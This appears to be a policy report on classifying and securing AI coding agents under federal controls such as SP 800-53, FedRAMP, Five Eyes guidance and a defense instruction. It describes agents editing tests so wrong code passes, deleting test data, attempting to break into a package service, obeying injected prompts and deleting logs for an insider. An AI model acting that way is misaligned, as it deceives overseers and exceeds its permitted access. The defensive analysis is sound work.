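One night the vendor points the "latest" label to a new model. The new model finishes more tasks, but when it can't fix the code, it sometimes changes the test to accept the wrong result. The agent's account, token and instructions stay the same.

The insider plan covers a change of model version, but only after someone learns of it. PS-3 in FedRAMP's *Personnel Security (PS)* has a blank for the conditions that require rescreening, and the ISSO has entered "new model version". Under FedRAMP's notice rules, this agent, which handles ten reports a day, could open 100 merge requests before anyone learns of the change. The supervising developer must answer for that work, even though the agent is in effect an unscreened new hire.

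In the privileged-user plan, none of the twelve controls reliably stops or detects the update. SI-4 monitors the account for unusual use, but a coding agent editing a test isn't unusual. The account's owner is accountable for an agent that has changed without the owner's knowledge.

The untrusted-software plan stops the update with CM-7(5), because the approved list names an exact model version and so rules out the "latest" setting. CM-4 then requires an impact analysis before anyone approves the new model. NIST's draft overlay extends that analysis to the model's behavior, because even a minor configuration change could significantly change that behavior. Precision Federal, a vendor that writes about federal compliance, argues that the catalog's existing controls can cover a silent version change even though the catalog doesn't mention one. The system owner is accountable for when and how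 the agency moves to a newer model.

### A combined plan

A combined plan can take identity from the privileged-user model, confinement from the untrusted-software model and monitoring from the insider model.

| Part | Source | Controls from the twelve | Added controls | Additional evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Privileged user | AC-2, AC-5, AU-3, IA-2 | IA-9, service authentication | A log entry that names the agent and the developer; a current list of owners |
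| Confinement | Untrusted software | AC-6, CM-4, CM-7(5), SC-7, SI-10 | AC-3(12), application access; CM-7(6), confined environments; SC-7(10), preventing data theft | Attempts to get a fake password out; test results for each model version |
| Monitoring | Insider | SI-4 | SI-4(21), probationary periods | Records of transcripts read and alerts handled |

PS-3 and PS-8 stay in the plan for the people who own, direct and review the agent. The ISSO notes that neither control applies to the agent and refers to the tests and monitoring that replace screening.

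None of the five added controls is in the moderate baseline. AC-3(12) is useful against the gradual addition of tools. According to FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)*, an application must declare the access it needs at installation, and the agency must approve any later change. A developer could then not connect the agent to a new service without anyone else knowing.

An agent has no job description, so the combined plan justifies its account by its task and gives the account an end date. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) reports that access reviews in regulated finance found service accounts with permissions that no role justified, because the access rules assumed that every account holder was an employee with a job description. The plan also names someone with the power to stop the agent. The same study argues that an agent without such a person fails the European Union's oversight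 rule for high-risk AI even if nobody attacks it. That rule doesn't bind a US agency, but it is a sensible test of whether the agent's named owner can actually stop it.

An additional check on each tool call could link the agent's identity to its monitoring. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a system that approves or denies each call under fixed rules and records the decision, reason and time in a signed log entry. Suspending an agent's credential takes effect within 30 seconds. The agency could add a rule that holds any bulk deletion until a person approves it, though the system would have to recognize a deletion inside a script.

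Under the combined plan, SC-7 keeps the database password from reaching the outside address, and the owner can suspend the agent without stopping other builds. The faulty script deletes only a disposable database. The new model must pass tests and is then monitored more closely, which may reveal its habit of changing tests. The altered malware scan and the deletion script still reach the reviewer, so the combined plan doesn't reduce the need for careful review. The account's owner is responsible for the agent's tasks, the system owner for its confinement, and the AO for accepting the remaining risk.

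The plan also takes staff time. Precision Federal describes drafting the security plan as the heaviest writing work in the authorization process but does not say how many hours it takes. The figures below are assumptions for one agent that handles ten reports a day, five days a week, for 50 weeks.

| Extra work | Assumption | Hours in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Writing plan entries | 15 entries at 3 hours each | 45 |
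| Building the sandbox and token service | One engineer for two weeks | 80 |
| Reading transcripts, at 15 minutes each | All of them for 7 weeks of trial periods, then one in five | 195 |
| Testing models | The first model and three updates, 16 hours each | 64 |
| Reviewing the account and its permissions | One hour a month | 12 |
| **Total** | | **396** |

That is about ten weeks of one person's work. Reviewing the agent's merge requests at 15 minutes each would take another 625 hours under any of the plans.

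Monitoring is the hardest part to extend to more agents. Reading ten agents' transcripts at the same rate would take 1,950 hours, while building the sandbox and testing the models would still take 144 hours if all ten shared them. The agency could read a smaller share of each agent's transcripts, since evidence about one copy of a model applies partly to the others. It could also provide the sandbox and token service as common controls, which other systems inherit. NIST warns that a common control can become a single point of failure. For example, a flaw in a shared package store could expose every project whose agents depend on it.

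## Do security agencies and standards bodies want a new category?

The ISSO in the grants example had to assemble the combined plan control by control because NIST has not yet published a set of controls for AI agents. But several official bodies have taken positions on how organizations should secure agents, and most want to extend the existing rules. Proposals for a separate category mainly concern how an agent proves its identity and leave the rest of the catalog mostly unchanged.

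### The Five Eyes guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* sets out the position with the broadest official backing. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with five partner agencies from the other Five Eyes countries and released it on May 1, 2026. The American partners were CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA).

The agencies call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and want organizations to manage their risks within existing security frameworks. That position alone would favor treating an agent as software. But the agencies also want developers to build each agent as a "distinct principal" with its own keys or certificates. A principal is any entity that a computer system can identify and grant access to, so each agent would have a separate identity, as in the privileged-user model.

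The agencies warn that an attacker can exploit a compromised agent "as an insider threat", using its legitimate access to steal data or disable defenses while the agent seems to work normally. They use the insider model to describe what an attacker can do with an agent, and don't propose screening agents as if they were staff. In one of their scenarios, the insider is a person. An organization gives an agent write access across its computers so that it can install updates. A malicious insider without administrator rights asks the agent to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them. The agent is a confused deputy, and AC-6(8) would have stopped the deletion because the person asking had no right to delete the logs.

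The agencies' recommendations draw on all three models, although the guidance does not sort them that way.

| Recommendation | Closest model | Nearest control |
|---|---|---|
| Increase access and autonomy in stages | Insider | SI-4(21), probationary periods |
| Divide work among roles with clear boundaries | Insider | AC-5, separation of duties |
| Compare behavior with a baseline and pause the agent if it departs from it | Insider | AC-2(12), atypical use of accounts |
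| Keep a register of agents and refuse access to any that are not on it | Privileged user | AC-2, account management |
| Issue credentials for high-impact actions only when needed | Privileged user | AC-6, least privilege |
| Isolate agents and deny them write access to logs | Untrusted software | CM-7(6), confined environments |
| Limit agents to approved tools and versions | Untrusted software | CM-7(5), authorized software |
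| Validate and filter everything the agent reads | Untrusted software | SI-10, input validation |

Each recommendation has a near equivalent in SP 800-53, which supports the agencies' case for using existing frameworks. The agencies add that governance designed for people does "not always translate effectively" to agents, but they don't say which mechanisms fail. Screening, signed access agreements and sanctions are the obvious candidates.

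The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. This is some of their weaker advice, because agents running the same model may all approve the same bad change. Their advice is stronger when they insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval.

The most restrictive recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading would rule out the payroll agent and probably the agent on the moderate-impact grants portal. Correcting the payroll system's documentation might count as a low-risk task even though the system is sensitive, but only if the agent's permissions are as narrow as its task. The guidance doesn't bind an AO, but an AO who approves a coding agent for sensitive code accepts a risk that CISA and the NSA have advised against,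 and the authorization package should explain why.

### NIST's planned overlays

NIST is working on more specific advice. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the security of AI development. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS on October 20, 2026, to comply with the executive order on "Super Intelligence". It did not change earlier documents, so both names remain in use.

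NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes an agent as a system that can make decisions and take action with limited human supervision. It doesn't classify the agent as a user or an insider. NIST says the catalog lets organizations manage AI risks with "methods similar to those required for any type of software". This is close to the untrusted-software model, although NIST doesn't say how far an agency should trust the software.

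In a January 2026 outline, NIST proposed an overview, NISTIR 8605, and four volumes of overlays. The last volume, NISTIR 8605D, would be the agent overlay and cover both single agents and groups of agents. NIST intended to issue drafts of the overview and the predictive AI volume by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. In early December 2026, the January outline was still the latest overlay text on the project page, which listed neither the agent overlay nor the two drafts due by June. For now, agencies have to tailor the controls themselves, and the Department of War has its own guide for doing so.

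According to the outline, NIST staff build an overlay by starting with a taxonomy of attacks on AI and matching the attacks to controls in SP 800-53. They note which of those controls the moderate baseline already includes, then tailor each one to the use case. The entry for each control identifies the attack that the control addresses, and can also suggest values for the control's blanks, change its wording or add technical advice.

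A method that starts from attacks can produce a useful list of controls without settling whether an agent is a user. It may help less where there is no attacker, as when the agent in the grants example deleted three weeks of test data. The outline relies on the taxonomy's 2025 edition, but a draft of the 2026 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), came out on November 9. Like the 2025 edition, the draft is organized partly around what attackers want, know and can do.

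NIST also assumes that the organization has already implemented the moderate baseline. That baseline includes screening and signed rules of behavior, so unless NIST addresses those controls, an agency that adopts the overlay would still have to work out what they mean for an agent. The outline's incomplete list for predictive AI contains no controls from the personnel security family or the identification and authentication family. A model that predicts machine failures has little need to log in to other systems, but the agent volume will almost certainly have to cover identity.

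In the outline's entry on least privilege, NIST tells organizations to set minimum access rights for "users, services, models, and pipelines". This suggests that NIST might address a model's access rights without first deciding what kind of user it is.

NIST's assumption of a moderate-impact system fits poorly with the Five Eyes advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks, though NIST may revise it after feedback. For now, an ISSO could reasonably conclude that NIST expects agencies to use AI in systems where a breach would do serious harm, while the security agencies would prefer to keep agents out of those systems.

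NIST would not require organizations to use the overlay even if it were finished, but an agency or an AO could make it mandatory for the systems they are responsible for.

### The request for information

In January 2026, NIST's AI center, CAISI, issued the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) to ask the public how to measure and improve the security of agents. The Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, counted more than 80 substantive comments in its roundup of the replies, *Securing AI Agent Systems*.

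Commenters most often said that NIST should add agent-specific material to SP 800-53 and its other frameworks instead of creating a parallel one. Amazon, Microsoft and Georgetown's CSET were among those who took this position. Many commenters also saw agents as different in kind from traditional software and chatbots, because agents combine unpredictable reasoning with delegated authority, memory and the ability to act. The two views are compatible, since NIST can cover a new kind of system within its existing frameworks.

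NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), published in May, reports wide agreement among commenters that agents present new threats and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organizations share information and promote standards. The summary imposes no requirements and adds no controls.

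Many of the commenters had a commercial interest in the answer. Large vendors already comply with NIST's frameworks and would have to pay to comply with another. Okta, which sells identity management, wanted agents to have "first-class digital identities", and CrowdStrike, which sells security software, wanted enforcement outside the model. The filings are therefore better evidence of what the industry is willing to build than of what would keep an agency's code safe.

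### Agents as a distinct class of identity

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS, makes the most detailed proposal for a separate category in *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026). It says organizations must treat agents as distinct from both human users and traditional service accounts. It argues that existing identity systems are designed for long-lived account holders whose behavior changes little from day to day, whereas an agent may exist for a single task, choose its own steps and pass part of the work to other agents.

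Under the proposal, each agent has its own permissions, separate from any that a person delegates to it. If the agent hands work to another agent, the permissions can only shrink, and revoking the original delegation should cancel every later delegation that depends on it.

For agents that need more assurance, the coalition also ties identity to a signed manifest, a record of the code the agent runs. An organization can also require the manifest to name the model and version. A separate service then checks that the loaded model matches the manifest. If the two don't match, the agent can't take high-impact actions, and the system starts to revoke its access.

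This would fix a serious weakness in the privileged-user plan for the grants portal, where the vendor could replace the model without changing the agent's account. If the manifest names the model version, the replacement would fail the check. But when the vendor hosts the model, the check still depends on evidence from the vendor.

The coalition is less clear about what counts as one agent. It recommends a separate identity for each running copy, but also one that lasts for the agent's whole life. An agency could do both by keeping a permanent entry for the agent's role and issuing a short-lived credential for each session. It would need to document this arrangement, because an auditor who asks how many agents it has could otherwise get either the number of roles, perhaps 3, or the number of sessions, perhaps 3,000.

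The proposal is less radical than "distinct from both" suggests, because the coalition wants organizations to keep their existing identity systems and extend them. The controls also vary with the agent's capability and the sensitivity of what it can reach. An agent that answers public questions can use a narrowly limited service account, while one that administers systems or deploys software needs short-lived credentials, continuous checks and human approval. A coding agent that edits build scripts probably belongs in the stricter group. The controls therefore depend mainly on the agent's risk rating rather than its category.

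NIST's August post on identity also calls for agents to be "first-class entities", but only if they stay tied to whoever operates them, which rules out an agent that is accountable to nobody. Ericsson's filing goes furthest toward the insider model by calling agents "new insiders", but it uses the term to argue for zero trust, in which being inside the network earns no trust.

The infrastructure for agent identities is also incomplete. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members develop identity standards, told NIST that identity systems are still maturing and that developers haven't yet implemented everything people expect of them. One commenter on NIST's August post, from a company called Hushmesh that has spent several years working on an alternative, argues that extending the current systems won't be enough, because an agent inherits the weaknesses of whoever runs it and other organizations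 have no way to check them. This is a problem for agents that work across many organizations, but much less so for an agent confined to a single agency's repository.

### An untrusted agent behind a trusted broker

Other proposals divide the agent's work among several programs instead of choosing one category for the agent. Project Navi (2026), a company that responded to the NCCoE's concept paper on agent identity, proposes a design called IronClaw for software-development agents. It puts an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged runner each in its own container. It grants permissions as "capability leases", and a person gives informed consent where the design calls for human approval.

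In such a design, the payroll agent would have no token for the code server. To open a merge request, it would send a structured request to the broker, an ordinary program with fixed rules. The broker would check that the agent had a current lease for that action on that repository and, if the rules required it, ask a person for approval. It would then pass the approved request to the runner, which would hold the token and open the merge request.

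An ISSO could document all of this with existing controls. The agent is untrusted software, the runner has a privileged account, and the broker enforces access (AC-3) and information flow (AC-4). A hijacked agent could still request something harmful, but it could get only what the rules and the person allowed.

The separation fails if the runner executes anything the agent wrote. Suppose the broker approves a request to build the payroll system, and the runner starts a build script that the agent edited. The agent's commands then run with the runner's privileges, even though the broker followed its rules. The runner should therefore perform only fixed operations, such as opening a merge request, and builds should run in a separate sandbox. The broker also becomes an attractive target, as OpenAI's package service did, so it should accept only short requests in a strict format.

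Project Navi bases the design on its own platform, so an AO would want independent tests before relying on it. But the general idea has wide support. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends gateways that accept an agent's credentials and pass on only limited, delegated ones. Perplexity, Elastic and the Frontier Model Forum called for at least one layer outside the model to enforce fixed rules in their filings to NIST. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued for virtual machines over containers because containers share the host's kernel. By that reasoning, an agency that adopts IronClaw should put at least the agent in a virtual machine.

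### A new kind of incident

US agencies have created one new category, but it classifies events rather than agents. Anthropic and Microsoft had both told NIST that the existing federal definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an authorized agent causes harm. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* introduced the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures.

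The definition excludes actions directed by the operator or by "any adversarial source", so a coding agent that leaks a password because of a hidden instruction would not have caused a control incident. OpenAI's spreadsheet agent, which tried to break into a package service because it couldn't open some files, fits the definition well. The agent that deleted the grants portal's test data is a borderline case. It had permission to delete records, but the definition also covers implicit policies, and there was arguably an implicit policy to keep the testers' work.

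Distinguishing hijacking from uninstructed behavior is useful because the two call for different responses, but investigators may need days to establish which occurred. An ISSO should make sure that, under the agency's procedures, the response starts when the harm appears and classification comes later.

The ten practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to organizations that use such agents. The document builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and incident guide, so even this new category was an addition to existing guidance.

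### What a new category would add to an overlay

The case for relying on existing controls is strong. NIST designed the Risk Management Framework for any kind of information system, and its definition of a user already includes some processes. All five controls the combined plan added were already in the catalog. An overlay can add them to the baseline and can also reword controls, so NIST could specify that screening applies to an agent's owner, or that "privileged command" includes commands an agent issues.

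An overlay applies only to systems whose owners adopt it, but a coding agent also acts on other systems. The payroll agent might submit its changes to a code server that another office runs, and that office has no reason to adopt an AI overlay if its server contains no AI. The server could then record the agent's work under the developer's name or a shared service account, even if the agent's own system followed the overlay carefully.

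A category in the main catalog could cover that server. NIST could add "agent" to the examples of account types in AC-2 and require each agent account's record to include its operator, the person who delegated authority and the model version. Every system has to implement AC-2, so the server's owner would have to distinguish agents from people and from ordinary programs. This modest change to one control wouldn't require NIST to decide whether an agent resembles an employee.

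A broader category would be harder to apply. Developers would disagree about whether it covered a scheduled script that calls a model once, or an editor's autocomplete feature that can now run shell commands. If agents faced stricter rules than other software, teams would have a reason to describe theirs as ordinary automation. Rules that depend on what a program can do, such as running commands or submitting code, are harder to avoid. A label also has little effect without requirements attached to it, as the existing term "non-person entity" shows.

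A separate status could also make it easier to blame the agent when something goes wrong. The Five Eyes agencies want organizations to define in advance who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns its risk. Any new account type should therefore require a named person or office, and the system should refuse access if none is listed.

In its January outline, NIST invites proposals for controls that SP 800-53 lacks, so the overlay project could lead to a change in the catalog. For now, the ISSO can use CA-3, which covers information exchanges between systems. Under that control, the agreement with the code server's owner can require the server to give agents their own accounts and to log both the agent and the developer for every change.

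## What do authorizing officials and ISSOs do now?

Authorizing officials have to decide on coding agents before NIST finishes its overlay. Agencies rarely publish authorization packages because they describe a system's weaknesses, so outsiders seldom see how officials decide, or whether an ISSO listed an agent under accounts or software.

The remaining evidence is indirect. A binding rule shows what officials must do, but not whether they comply. A playbook shows what an agency's experts recommend, and a product authorization shows that a vendor's service passed an assessment. Surveys collect what people report about their own agencies. A named official's account is more concrete but covers only one office. Defense practice is the easiest to trace because the Department of War (DoW) has issued both binding rules and detailed recommendations on AI-written code.

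### The defense rule on "unverified input"

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), DoW Instruction 8430.01, took effect on September 8. It binds the department's components, meaning the military services, combatant commands and defense agencies. It covers their software, including national security systems, but exempts research and prototypes until they move into acquisition or operational use. A component must request an exception to depart from the instruction.

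The central provision of paragraph 3.6, on AI in software development, classes AI-generated code as "unverified input", even when it comes from an approved tool. Components must give this code, including scripts and automated tests, the same or similar review and security testing as code that people write. Before the code enters a codebase, a person or tool must check it for vulnerabilities, subtle bugs, license problems and badly implemented security controls.

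The Department of War's instruction requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to "security- or safety-critical functionality". Other changes need an explicit review, but the instruction doesn't specify that a human must do it. A component that lets automated tools review some of its developers' own changes could argue that automated review is enough for an agent's changes too. Components could therefore sort changes by risk, as Meta does, but the instruction's glossary doesn't define "security-critical". A change to the grants portal's malware scan clearly qualifies, but it's less clear whether a change to a build script does, so the ISSO should list such files in the security plan.

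Developers and their teams remain "fully accountable" for code they generate or modify with AI, and the government also remains responsible for the result. This resembles the privileged-user model, in which a named person is responsible for what the agent does.

The instruction also requires each tool a team uses to have explicit approval through the department's cybersecurity process. The vendor must guarantee by contract that it won't share government data and prompts or use them to train outside models, and designated authorities must be able to audit the tool's use. Non-public code may go only into generative AI services that are approved and "reside on DoW information systems". A developer who connects an agent to a vendor's ordinary commercial service breaks this rule as soon as the agent reads a non-public file. The instruction doesn't define "DoW information systems", so an ISSO who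 plans to use a commercial cloud should ask the AO early whether it counts.

Software teams must also record the models and versions they used to generate or test software. This is difficult if the agent uses a vendor's "latest" label, because the team then has to record the version in every session. Otherwise, the evidence package could list the wrong version for a code change made the night the model was updated.

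| Provision of paragraph 3.6 | What it governs | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Review and test AI-generated code like other code | The code | Untrusted software |
| Have a person approve security- and safety-critical changes | The code | Untrusted software |
| Record the models and versions used | The code's origin | Untrusted software |
| Use only authorized tools | The tool | Untrusted software |
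| Let designated authorities audit and monitor use | The tool and its users | Privileged user |
| Hold developers accountable | People | Privileged user |
| Train development teams in the risks of AI-generated code | People | Privileged user |

None of these provisions reflects the insider model, gives the agent its own identity, limits its credentials or confines it while it runs. The glossary has no entry for "agent". A developer could follow paragraph 3.6 exactly and still run an authorized agent in a personal session with saved cloud credentials, as long as the code went through review afterward.

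Other parts of the instruction partly fill this gap. Components must authorize, monitor and protect their build and release pipelines as critical infrastructure. They must also arrange adversarial tests that cover pipelines and source code repositories as well as finished applications. An assessor could ask the testers to plant a malicious prompt in a repository and see how the agent responds.

### Six levels of autonomy

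The Department of War (DoW) playbook on AI in the software development lifecycle (AI4SDLC) covers more of what an agent does while it works. The *#AI4SDLC* home page describes the playbook's separate guides, or "plays", as practical guidance, so they don't bind a team as the instruction does. The play on agent workflows recommends reviewing outcomes for large teams of agents and defines six levels of autonomy.

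| Level | What the AI may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, suggest | Give advice only | Decides independently |
| 1, draft | Write snippets, plans and checklists | Applies any changes by hand |
| 2, propose | Prepare a set of changes and a test plan | Approves or rejects them |
| 3, bounded execution | Run commands in a constrained environment | Monitors and can roll back |
| 4, create a merge request | Submit changes with supporting evidence | Decides whether to merge |
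| 5, merge or deploy | Release changes without approval | Monitors and handles exceptions |

A level applies to a task rather than to a product or team, so a developer might use level 0 for a sensitive redesign and level 2 for routine tests in the same session. The agent on the grants portal works at level 3 when it runs tests and at level 4 when it opens a merge request. DoW recommends level 4 for routine library updates and advises most teams against level 5, which needs executive authorization. A working group is reviewing the scale, so the numbers may change.

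The recommended starting point depends on the impact level (IL), the department's scale for the sensitivity of data that a cloud service may hold. IL2, the lowest in use, covers public information, and IL6 covers classified data up to Secret. Teams above IL2 should stay at autonomy levels 0 and 1 until they have set up their governance and tested it on their own kinds of data. At those autonomy levels a person applies every change, so this starting point excludes anything this report would classify as a coding agent.

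That default covers much defense software. Under the Department of War's instruction, source code with a specific military or space application is controlled technical information, a type of controlled unclassified information. The department's cloud rules put such information at IL4 or higher. A team writing code for a weapon would therefore start without a coding agent, though a team maintaining a public website could start with one. The playbook doesn't set a passing score for the governance tests, so two teams with the same data could reach level 4 at very different times.

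A team also can't avoid the stricter rules by writing its code in a less sensitive environment. DoW warns that software developed at IL2 for use at IL5 has to meet IL5 constraints.

### Behavior files, boundaries and service accounts

How well an autonomy level limits an agent depends on how it is enforced. The playbook relies mainly on the persona file, a text file that sets out an agent's role, its limits and when to ask a person. DoW wants these files to say "you must not" rather than "try not to", because mandatory wording may work where softer wording fails. But a persona file is still text in the model's input, and a malicious bug report can contradict it. The playbook acknowledges this danger and adds automated scans and human approval.

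An ISSO should also match each level to permissions. At level 4, the agent's token should let it open a merge request but not approve one, and at level 0 the agent should have no shell or write access. Otherwise the level records only the agent's instructions, which are weak evidence of what it can do.

The playbook's boundary rule treats the agent as software. AI-generated code, behavior files and automated pipeline steps must fit inside the system's authorization boundary, or the team has to seek a formal update to its ATO. Including behavior files gives the ISSO a reason to place them under change control. DoW also calls them security artifacts and recommends limiting who can edit them.

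The playbook follows the privileged-user model for access. Teams should set an agent's limits as they would for a service account, with least privilege, an explicit scope, regular reviews and an audit trail. An agent that shares its service account with other programs would still be hard to trace. For groups of agents, DoW also wants each log entry to include the original objective, the agent that gave the instruction and the tool used. An ISSO could ask for the same logging for a single agent.

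The motto of this play, "Autonomy is earned, not assumed", sounds more like the insider model. A team gives an agent more freedom after the agent has done well, as a manager would with a new employee. In practice, though, the team mostly tests its own arrangements, such as approval steps and data rules.

DoW's documents differ on who is accountable for an agent's work. Under the playbook, it is the person who reviews and approves the work, and for contractors the chain of accountability runs through government officials. Under the instruction, it is developers and their teams. If one developer directs the agent and another approves the merge, the second is accountable under the playbook, and at least the first is accountable under the instruction. The instruction is binding, but a security plan should name both people and state what each is accountable for.

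### "Team members" without personnel controls

The Department of War's playbook, *Navigating the AI Autonomy Continuum*, defines an agent as "a software system", but some of its language suggests that agents are colleagues. It describes patterns in which AI serves as a tool, a team member or a fully autonomous team. In the "team member" pattern, an agent carries out a whole task, such as updating a library and opening a merge request, after a person starts it.

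This team member gets the same kind of controls as an account. Teams should register the agent, let it open merge requests but not merge them, and log every action under the name of the person who triggered it. The Department of War doesn't suggest screening the agent or having it sign anything. It recommends the simple tool pattern for authentication code and allows only review assistance on cryptography, so a team may use agents freely in one part of a system and hardly at all in another.

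The Department of War's *Leading Practices for Code Completion and Generation* tells teams to treat AI output like a merge request from a junior developer, and to "always review, never assume". It covers tools that assist people and leaves fully autonomous agents to later plays. The comparison is helpful for reviewing code, but a junior developer, unlike an agent, has passed a background check and can lose the job. Someone who took the comparison literally might assume that an agent needs only as much confinement as a new employee.

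The Department of War's *Fundamentals for Designing an AI-Augmented Tool Chain* follows the software model closely. It calls for strict limits on outgoing connections, logs of prompts and agent actions, and automatic blocking of unauthorized models and packages. These measures add the runtime protection that paragraph 3.6 lacks, but they are optional.

### The model as a component

The instruction also requires AI tools to meet the cybersecurity requirements in the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025). The guide divides an AI system into a model and an infrastructure layer, the computers and software that host the model. Only the infrastructure layer needs an ATO, because the department treats the model as technology below the level of a system.

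The model instead goes through the Assess Only process. A team examines where the model came from, how the developer trained it, and how it performed in scans and security tests. The results go into the infrastructure layer's authorization package, which the AO reviews as a whole. This makes the model a component, consistent with the untrusted-software model. The guide mentions controls including integrity checks (SI-7), code analysis (SA-11(1)) and agreements under which suppliers report problems (SR-8).

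Adding a model to an authorized system will "typically not require a new system authorization", but the AO makes the final decision and should expect to reauthorize if the risk changes. Defense AOs can apply this when a vendor releases a new model, but they still have to judge how much more capable a model can be before the risk has changed.

The two-part division doesn't fully fit a coding agent, because the runtime isn't part of the model and, if it runs on a developer's laptop, isn't part of the layer that hosts the model either. An ISSO who followed the division strictly could collect thorough evidence about the model and the hosting layer but none about the runtime, which is the program with shell access. The runtime should have its own entry in the package.

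The Department of Defense also requires an agreement when an AI system interacts with systems outside its boundary. One purpose is to stop network defenders from mistaking the AI's activity for an attack. But defenders who have learned to expect a coding agent's traffic may also ignore it after someone hijacks the agent. The agreement should therefore describe the agent's normal activity, including which servers it contacts and what it does there.

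Another provision makes AOs responsible for security risk but not for model performance, although performance results should inform their decisions. The two are hard to separate with a coding agent. When the grants portal's agent deleted three weeks of test data, its poor performance caused a loss of availability, which is a security risk.

The guide appears in a binding instruction, but the Department of Defense describes its contents as tailoring guidance and best practices, and lets those involved choose the requirements that are appropriate and feasible. A tool could therefore comply with the instruction even if they chose very few requirements. Defense teams choose their controls from CNSSI 1253, the catalog for national security systems, even when their system isn't one, so a control that NIST omits from its moderate baseline may still be mandatory for them.

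### Buying coding tools for sensitive data

DoW is also looking for AI coding tools for sensitive projects. Its call for solutions, CDAO_26-01, emphasizes security, data handling and IL5 compliance, according to Tapley's *When AI Writes Code, Who Governs the Dependencies?* Tapley writes for Sonatype, which sells software for managing the outside packages that programs depend on. Tapley warns of a structural risk in the initiative, and the article's title suggests that the risk involves those packages.

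IL5 covers sensitive unclassified data, including data in unclassified national security systems. Compliance concerns where a tool's data goes and how well the service protects it, not whether an agent may run commands or open merge requests. Under the playbook, a team that gets an IL5 coding agent should still begin at levels 0 and 1, where the team can use it for little besides advice. Buying the tool and authorizing its full use are therefore likely to be separate decisions, perhaps months apart.

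### What a FedRAMP certification covers

Civilian agencies often start from a product that FedRAMP has certified. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a FedRAMP 20x Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, the service through which other programs use its models. FedRAMP 20x is a newer route that relies more on automated evidence. The announcement mentions software development as one of agencies' uses for AI. An ISSO might reasonably think that the authorization covers an agent built on the API.

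A FedRAMP certification covers only the vendor's cloud service, within the boundary the vendor defined, and the agency still has to authorize its own use of that service. A product's entry in the FedRAMP marketplace shows its certification type, path and class, and separately counts the letters in which agencies have granted an authority to operate (ATO) or an authority to use. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP ATO for AI Platforms* stresses that FedRAMP never issued ATOs itself. According to the consultancy, the 2026 rules now let many vendors get certified without an agency sponsor. A certified product may therefore be one whose risk no authorizing official has yet accepted.

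For the grants portal's agent, the division looks like this.

| Part | Could the vendor's certification cover it? | What the agency has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Yes | Whether the certified service suits the data, and which model version to use |
| Runtime and sandbox | Only if the vendor hosts them | What the agent can reach, and which commands it can run |
| Token for the code server | No | Which repositories it covers, and when it expires |
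| Instruction files | No | Who may change them |
| Merge approval | No | Who approves, and how closely they review |

If the vendor hosts the whole agent, as GitHub does with Copilot's cloud agent, more of these parts can fall inside the vendor's boundary. The ISSO should check that the vendor's certification covers the coding product itself, because a company may get one service certified and sell another under a similar name.

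GSA (2025), the agency that houses FedRAMP, announced FedRAMP's fast track for "conversational AI engines" that federal workers use routinely. It wasn't designed around coding agents. To qualify, a service must offer single sign-on, role-based access and automatic account management, and it must keep customers' data separate. FedRAMP also wants evidence of demand, either from at least five large agencies or through a recommendation from the federal council of chief information officers. These requirements are sensible for a service that people log in to and ask questions, but they don't test whether an agent will follow instructions in a comment in someone else's code.

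The same division applies in defense. The Department of War requires cloud software to have a suitable FedRAMP authorization, and its own AOs must then issue and maintain an ATO. According to the Department of Defense's guide, a FedRAMP authorization counts as IL2 approval, but more sensitive data requires additional controls. A defense AO can build on a provisional authorization from the Defense Information Systems Agency, which assesses cloud services for the whole department.

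### What surveys find

Four surveys from 2026 give some idea of how far practice has come.

| Survey | Respondents | Paid for or published by | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market Connections, May | 275 federal IT and security leaders | Netskope, a security vendor | 78% want agents treated as managed entities; 24% can see most of what AI does through APIs |
| Booz Allen, April | More than 100 federal IT and security decision-makers | Booz Allen, a government contractor | 58% have deployed or are piloting agents; 22% haven't settled who is accountable for an incident |
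| MeriTalk and ICF | 100 federal IT decision-makers | MeriTalk, a news outlet, and ICF, a consultancy | 45% use agents in at least one working process |
| Cloud Security Alliance, March | Organizations in many industries | Aembit, an identity vendor | 68% can't clearly tell agents' actions from people's |

Market Connections' *From Policy to Practice*, a survey of civilian and defense agencies, has the most direct bearing on classification. Only 11% of respondents had fully integrated AI into their zero trust architecture, and 13% enforced security policy consistently across agents, applications, devices and cloud services. Netskope's *Federal AI Security Playbook* (2026) uses the 11% figure to introduce its advice on closing the gap. People sometimes attribute the survey to MeriTalk, probably because MeriTalk published an article about it by a Netskope employee.

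In the most relevant survey result, 78% of respondents agreed that agencies should treat AI agents and tools as "managed entities" within zero trust, not as exceptions to it (wording from Kovalsky, *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*). Market Connections summarizes the survey as "near-universal agreement" that AI should be governed like any other identity. That overstates the result, because more than a fifth of respondents didn't agree, and "managed entity" can describe a laptop or an application as easily as an account. The result counts against leaving agents unmanaged, but it doesn't show whether respondents favor the privileged-user model or the untrusted-software model.

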